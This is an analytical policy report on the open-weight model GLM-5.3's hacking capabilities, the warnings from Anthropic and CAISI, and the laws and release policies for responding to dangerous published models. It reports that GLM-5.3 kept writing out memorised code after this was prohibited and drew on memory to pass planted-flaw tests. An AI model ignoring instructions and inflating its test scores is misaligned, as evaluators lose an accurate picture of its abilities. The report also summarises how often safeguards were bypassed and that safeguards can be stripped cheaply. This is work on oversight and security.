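Anthropic also had people use the full model to look for previously unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The work took less than an hour of human attention, spread over a day. The researchers reported the flaws privately to the browser's maintainer, as they would any others.

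The warning also covered the model's safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. That comparison may make closed models look safer than they are. Uren describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The two models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Those models and their safeguards were older, but the case shows that a closed model can also help a criminal for some time before anyone stops him. The developer of a closed model can still close the criminal's account once it discovers the misuse.

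### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

The difference between 50 and 56 successes is too small to show which model is better. If the attempts were independent and both models had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. But the results are also compatible with Mythos Preview having a true success rate 50 percent higher than GLM-5.3's. The attempts were probably not independent, because the test had 41 flaws and each model presumably tried each one ten times. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that on a harder internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 percent and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. These results are even weaker evidence of a difference between the two, but they do distinguish both from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which never succeeded.

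Z.ai's score of 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 is not directly comparable with the 57.2 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. CAISI counts the share of steps towards a complete attack that a model achieves. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company ran each task in three versions and credited the model with everything it achieved in any of them. This method favours the model somewhat. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4 percent, three points more than CAISI did.

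The security company Irregular tested the official release in October on 13 more realistic scenarios, in which an attack has several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. The company had begun to see similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months on long attacks. AISI had also found a longer lag on whole networks than on short tasks. The four-month estimate may therefore be too short for the long attacks that hospitals and banks have most reason to fear.

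Irregular also found a reason to distrust some test results. It had planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which makes a planted change easier to spot. The model repeatedly wrote out remembered code even when Irregular prohibited it. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memory may inflate the scores of both open and closed models without changing the gap between them. Comparing code with a remembered original also can't reveal a flaw that is in both, so memory is a weak explanation for Anthropic's browser attack, which used flaws that nobody had reported.

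### Anthropic's interest in the warning

Anthropic sells access to closed models and was planning to offer shares to the public, as Tom's Hardware notes. Anthropic used the warning to argue that governments should test very capable models and that developers should put safeguards around them. Open-weight developers would find such safeguards much harder to maintain, so a rule requiring them would help Anthropic's business. Lawfare relays a claim from an unnamed source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every few months.

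Sources outside Anthropic support the main findings. CAISI had reached a broadly similar conclusion 12 days earlier, and Irregular added a third set of tests. Z.ai itself had announced that the model's hacking abilities had grown faster than expected. The week after Flash came out, the programmer jyn argued in *a year to fix security* that cheap models capable of dangerous hacking were now available to anyone. When Anthropic's warning appeared, jyn noted the company's financial motive but still agreed with the warning. The conflict of interest matters more for Anthropic's comparison of safeguards, because the company chose which techniques to try on its own models.

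Anthropic also conceded part of Z.ai's argument. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders secure their systems, and Anthropic wants defenders to have capable models. The companies disagree about whether equipping defenders requires giving the same model to everyone. Z.ai's public release gives the model to criminals as well as to the maintainer of a small project whom Anthropic would never have invited to join Project Glasswing.

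### Attacks after the release

By 6 October, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for 39 days. Nobody had yet publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to an article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (summarised in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. WannaCry spread around the world 28 days after the leak of EternalBlue, so the absence of anything similar is some evidence against the most alarming predictions.

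It reveals much less about quieter attacks, which can go unnoticed for months, as Bilge and Dumitras found. Even when a victim notices a break-in, the traces rarely show which model the attacker used. In the case Uren describes, investigators could name the models only because they obtained a copy of the hacker's working files, which also contained his résumé. A more careful attacker running GLM-5.3 on a private machine would leave no such files and no customer account for investigators to find.

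The cost of running the full model may also have limited misuse. Cornelißen lists the most compressed version at 217 GB and the uncompressed one at about 1.5 terabytes. A computer costing around €10,000 could barely load a moderately compressed copy. He points out that anyone able to afford such equipment could already have paid for Z.ai's online service, so the release lowered the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggested. They did, however, gain a copy that no company could switch off. Flash is less than half the size of the full model, and Anthropic's $20.40 experiment suggests that it is good enough for attacks on known flaws.

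### Whether the warnings attracted attackers

The two September warnings named an open-weight model with a real hacking capability, but attackers already had good reason to know about it. Z.ai had published the model's hacking scores on 14 August, and the model card described its hacking abilities under a separate heading. Unrestricted derivatives were available before either warning appeared. For anyone who follows new models, CAISI and Anthropic mainly confirmed Z.ai's claims. Other people may have learned more from Anthropic's warning, because it reached the general press and included a price for a working attack.

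No published measurement shows how many people obtained GLM-5.3 because of the warnings, and Hugging Face's rolling monthly download counts would be poor evidence. When CAISI published on 17 September, the model was only 20 days old, so its monthly total would have kept rising anyway. From about 27 September, the busy first days after the release began to drop out of the total, which could have hidden an increase after Anthropic's warning two days later. Hugging Face could partly answer the question by publishing daily downloads of GLM-5.3 and its derivatives, with Kimi K3's for comparison. Those figures would still not distinguish criminals from maintainers who had read the same warning and wanted to check their own code.

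## What laws, company policies and response plans provide for

Written rules determined few of the decisions that Z.ai, Hugging Face, Anthropic and the US government made about GLM-5.3. Most existing rules either govern the decision to release a model or were written for models that the developer can still switch off. The parts that apply to published weights are spread across research papers, a European law, US proposals and the release policy of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

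### A framework for models the developer still controls

Cybersecurity teams have standard procedures for handling a break-in. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts them for AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. It lists five corrections a developer can make: blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing a capability or feature, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. The developer can also combine them, for example by filtering out designs for chemical weapons while limiting the rate of requests.

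The work has four stages:

1. Preparation: the developer identifies threats, sets the triggers for a correction and decides who has the authority to order one. It also arranges fallback options for customers who might lose service.
2. Monitoring: it collects data on how the model behaves and how people use it, and passes worrying cases to the people who can decide.
3. Execution: it applies the correction, and tells regulators and customers.
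4. Follow-up: it repairs the model, restores service and reviews what went wrong.

A hypothetical case in the paper illustrates the stages. A company raises the limit on how many requests customers can make per hour, which makes AI agents practical for the first time. Journalists then reveal that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team already has a plan for this kind of misuse. It calls an emergency meeting with the chief information security officer and restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. It also informs government agencies and other AI companies. Several months later, after identifying the culprits, it lifts the limit again.

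O'Brien, Ee and Williams exclude open-source models because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" on them. If the company in the example had published its weights, it could restore the hourly limit on its own service, but agents on private machines would keep running.

Most of the preparation stage would still be useful to a developer of open weights, which can decide in advance what evidence would lead it to act, who can take down its pages on model hubs at a weekend, and whom to call at the companies whose software the model can attack. But the paper's first recommendation is that developers of the most capable models keep control over access to them, so the paper is partly an argument against publishing those models' weights at all.

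### Telling defenders about a capability

Anyone who discovers a dangerous capability can warn defenders privately, even when no one controls the model's weights. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a system for these warnings, based on the way security researchers report software flaws. The discoverer would report the capability to a government coordinator, who would pass the report to the agencies responsible for defence in that field. For example, a report that a model helps people modify viruses would go to health and biosecurity officials, and a report about hacking would go to cybersecurity officials.

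Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had no such coordinator when he discovered the weakness in DNA screening, so he had to find suppliers and experts himself. With a coordinator, the search for people to write the patch could have been shorter, though writing it might have taken just as long. A coordinator would be even more useful to someone without Horvitz's contacts.

CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents with the agency and with one another. It defines an incident mainly as something that endangers an AI system, such as an attacker tampering with a company's chatbot. If someone uses GLM-5.3 to break into a hospital's network, this definition treats the attack as an ordinary break-in, because the AI system is the attacker's tool and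 works as intended. The hospital can still report the attack to CISA, but the playbook gives it little reason to find out which model the attacker used.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese AI system within 72 hours of its release. CAISI, which is part of that department, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Under the CNAS proposal, it would have been due by 31 August. Three days may be enough to run standard tests, but that leaves little time to check surprising results or tell software makers privately before publication. CNAS also wants monthly meetings with allies and advice for cloud companies on testing models from developers they do not trust.

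Under the same proposal, CISA would issue advisories on Chinese models and set up a centre where companies exchange information about AI threats. It is unclear whether the agency will get this role. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA had no visible part in the White House's new AI security project.

In September 2026, the month of the GLM-5.3 warnings, CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued an advisory about Chinese AI companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies, including Z.ai, of copying American models by training on their answers. The defences it recommends are for AI companies that want to prevent such copying. A hospital could not use them against an attacker who has GLM-5.3.

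CISA can give federal civilian agencies orders as well as advice, a power NHS Digital lacked over hospitals before WannaCry. In June, CISA ordered the agencies to patch their riskiest flaws first, ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports. The order does not bind private hospitals, water companies or the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

Two reviews from 2026 treat the period after release as an unsolved problem, but neither sets out who should do what in the days after a dangerous model is found. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems with open-weight models, some of which concern monitoring what happens to models in circulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that safeguards will fail to prevent some incidents, so it recommends building up society's ability to absorb them, for example by strengthening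 critical infrastructure and the institutions that respond to new threats.

### What a European order could reach

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it. The provider is normally the company that developed the model and put it on the European market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing.

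The Commission's AI Office can first evaluate the model. It may then open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding. The Commission can ask the provider to reduce a risk to the whole Union only if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act sets no emergency timetable for these steps.

For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as getting the product back or disabling its use. If the same meanings apply to models, a provider of open weights can only partly withdraw a model and can hardly recall it at all. An order to Z.ai could cover its own hub pages and its online service for European customers, but not the copies that other people hold.

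Article 93 also applies only to providers, so an order to Z.ai would not bind Hugging Face or a hosting company. It usually would not reach the people who make unrestricted derivatives either, because under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the safeguards of a model like GLM-5.3 can be removed for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, which is a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. The Commission would have to rely on other laws or voluntary cooperation to have such a derivative taken off a hub.

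An order could still be worthwhile. Many companies download models only from the developer's own page, and a formal finding by the Commission would give hubs and hosting companies a reason to act. The order would also draw attention to the model, as any public warning would.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for the most capable models. Companies that sign it recognise that they should keep assessing and reducing risks after a model is on the market, in cooperation with others who use or build on it. The code also covers incident reporting, according to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, for example, the developer has two days to make a first report after learning of the model's involvement, but the developer of an open-weight model may never learn of it.

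### From monitoring to bans in the United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the US government not to restrict open weights, because the evidence of danger was insufficient. It recommended collecting evidence about the risks, evaluating it against thresholds set in advance, and acting if a model crossed them, possibly by restricting access. This was reasonable advice for future releases, but restricting access to a model that is already public comes too late to achieve much, and the NTIA did not plan the response in detail.

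The House committees on China and homeland security proposed much stronger measures in their report of 20 November 2026, but these would apply to Chinese models whether or not they are dangerous. The report makes 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The two chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. Mint reports that an order made public in October already banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems.

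One group of recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and years later Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model would be harder to find than a radio on a tower, because people can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

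DoorDash offers one possible example of better record-keeping. The company told the committees that it checks the hash of each model file, permits only secure file formats and treats model output as untrusted. If someone discovered a backdoor in a particular file, DoorDash could use the hash to find out quickly whether it was running that file. But a hash identifies only exact copies, so this check would miss a renamed and altered version inside a product DoorDash had bought from someone else.

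Removing a model from an organisation's systems protects the organisation from faults in that model, but does not stop an attacker from using the same model against it. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

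The recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defences are more relevant to such an attack. If the first bank shares within hours what it has learned about the attacker's methods, the others may be able to close the same gap before the attacker reaches them. They need the model's name less urgently, although knowing it would help researchers learn how often attackers use open weights.

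The recommendations may not become law in this form, because both chairmen are Republicans and the Democrats are about to take control of the House. In MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*, a Democratic committee official said the new majority would try to reverse cuts to federal agencies and hire cybersecurity staff faster. Those steps would probably do more against attackers than a ban on federal use. A separate bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

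Another bill, with sponsors from both parties, would create a board inside CISA to investigate the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI. ExecutiveGov reports that the board could recommend changes but not enforce them, and that nobody would face liability because of its findings. That might make victims more willing to cooperate. Outsiders rarely learn which model an attacker used, a gap that the GLM-5.3 case exposed and the board could fill.

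### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The company puts each unreleased model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk, so a model could be in the lowest tier for chemical and biological dangers and the highest for cyberattacks. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the tiers.

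| Tier | How the model compares with others | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses the risk against its red lines and reduces it; the ethics committee approves |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The same, and DeepSeek documents a sufficient safety margin below its red lines |

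When DeepSeek tests models intended for open release, it leaves out the safeguards of its online service because people who download the weights will not have them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It also considers a staged release for L2 models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

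A model's tier depends partly on what DeepSeek's competitors have already published. On ExploitBench, the test of building browser attacks, the best open-weight score was 32 percent before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 percent by Z.ai's own measurement. Judged by this test alone, a DeepSeek model that scored 45 percent would have been in L2 on 27 August and in L1 two days later.

The rule makes sense if attackers already have an equally capable model, but it lets the least cautious developer lower the requirements for everyone who compares models this way. A second model can add danger even if it scores lower, for example because it runs on cheaper machines.

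The red lines could limit this effect if they describe absolute dangers, but L1 models do not need the red-line analysis. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that DeepSeek acknowledges the lines rest mainly on expert judgement. The people who apply them are mostly DeepSeek staff. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management, security, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

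News coverage of DeepSeek's policy mentions only steps taken before a model is published. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Even so, DeepSeek has published more about safety than most of its competitors. The Bulgarian article cites SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6 percent, or about 31.

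### The documents compared

| | *Deployment corrections* (2023) | Coordinated disclosure (2024) | CISA playbook (2025) | AI Act, Article 93 | DeepSeek's policy (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Thresholds that the developer sets in advance | Someone discovers a dangerous capability | An attack on an AI system, or a flaw in one | A breach of the rules, or serious concern about a risk to the Union | The model's tier, before release |
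| Who decides | People the developer has named in advance | A government coordinator, then the agencies responsible | Each organisation, voluntarily | The European Commission | The ethics committee, for L2 and L3 |
| Contacts | Customers, regulators, other AI companies | Agencies responsible for defence | CISA and its partners | The provider | Outside experts, when needed |
| Action on hubs | None, since the developer controls access | None | None | The provider can have to take down its own page | None after release |
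| Public statement | Notice to customers | Private report first | Possible CISA advisory | No set procedure | None reported |
| Defensive work | Fallback systems for customers | Agencies prepare defences | Shared advice on detection and repair | Measures by the provider | Changes to the model before release |
| Rehearsal | Written plans, and a review after each incident | None | Two exercises in 2024 | None | None reported |

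The row on hubs is the emptiest. Article 93 can require a developer to take down its own page, but none of these documents covers what a hub should do about copies and derivatives that other people have uploaded. Nobody appears to have rehearsed a response to a dangerous open-weight model. A company can test a shutdown of its own service in an afternoon, but a rehearsal for published weights would have to involve the developer, several hubs, software makers and at least one government agency.

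### The GLM-5.3 release under these rules

Applying the documents to the GLM-5.3 release shows which decisions a written rule could have settled.

Z.ai decided on its own to delay releasing the weights for two weeks. Under DeepSeek's policy, GLM-5.3 would have needed a committee's approval, because it was far better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model. It is less clear whether the model belonged in L2 or L3. CAISI judged it to be about four months behind the leading American models, which suggests L2. Anthropic found it roughly equal to Mythos Preview, which suggests L3 if Mythos Preview represents the frontier. Under the policy, someone at Z.ai would have had to settle this question in writing before 28 August, but the release might still have gone ahead.

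The European Commission could already impose fines when Z.ai announced the model on 14 August. To stop publication, the Commission would have had to evaluate the model and issue a request within two weeks, without an emergency procedure. After the weights were published, a request could have affected Z.ai's own pages and service, but not the derivatives that other developers published within days.

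Z.ai also chose which security partners could test the model early. No rule required it to include a government laboratory, and a coordinated disclosure system run by the US government would have had no authority over a Chinese company. Private contact between the two governments might have helped, but they had no agreed channel for it. The US government did not announce an AI incident channel with China until 25 September, four weeks after the release, Axios reported. How useful the channel is in a similar case will depend on whether both governments count the release of a dangerous model as an incident, or only an attack carried out with one.

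CAISI and Anthropic then decided separately when to warn the public and how much to reveal. CNAS's proposed 72-hour deadline would have settled when CAISI should give its warning, but not how to weigh the attention hazard. Anthropic did follow an established procedure when it privately reported new browser flaws to the browser's maintainer. This was probably the best-planned part of the response, because software makers have handled such reports for decades.

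Hugging Face improvised more. It could apply its content policy to a derivative advertised for hacking, but it took down one such page and left a similar one online. In a response plan, it could have required its moderators to search for related pages whenever they remove a model, and to notify other hubs. It could also have decided in advance whether a warning from a government laboratory is a reason to review a model's derivatives.

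No plan assigned anyone the most important decision, which was how to fix thousands of flaws in open-source software before attackers found them. Anthropic and Z.ai both sent reports to maintainers who were already overloaded. A disclosure system can deliver a report to the right person, but the repair still needs funding.

### Restriction, preparation and openness

People who agree on these facts disagree about what to do. Some want to keep the most dangerous models from being published. O'Brien, Ee and Williams want developers to retain control over access, and Anthropic wants governments to test very capable models and require safeguards. The case for this is strongest when a capability has no good defence, such as help with a virus that has no vaccine. Response plans can do little after such a release, and even a few months' delay is valuable. But every country with a capable developer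 would have to take part. Neither American rules nor a ban on federal use would have kept Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

Toner, Bernardi and colleagues, and Uren put more weight on preparation because others will eventually reach the same capability. Governments can fund software fixes and require critical organisations to install them without any foreign developer's consent. These measures also protect against closed models that criminals have stolen or jailbroken. But preparation has been slow, as the backlog of unfixed flaws in open-source software showed. Supporters of restriction can reply that defenders need more time, which only a delay in publication can provide.

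Z.ai and Hugging Face defend open release because it gives small defenders the same tools as large ones. DeepSeek similarly argues that open weights strengthen society's overall defences, although its policy allows for exceptions. The Hugging Face team's use of GLM-5.2 after the break-in supports their case, but it does not show how soon the public should get such a model. If a developer gives defenders access first, as Z.ai did for two weeks, the dispute is partly about how long that period should last and who may join when the developer cannot check every volunteer.

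Anyone who holds one of these positions has reason to want a response plan. A government that restricts dangerous models must still expect leaks, like that of Meta's LLaMA, and releases from abroad. A company that publishes its weights could make a more convincing case for doing so by naming, before each release, the people who will respond to a hub, a software maker or a hospital if the model turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested.
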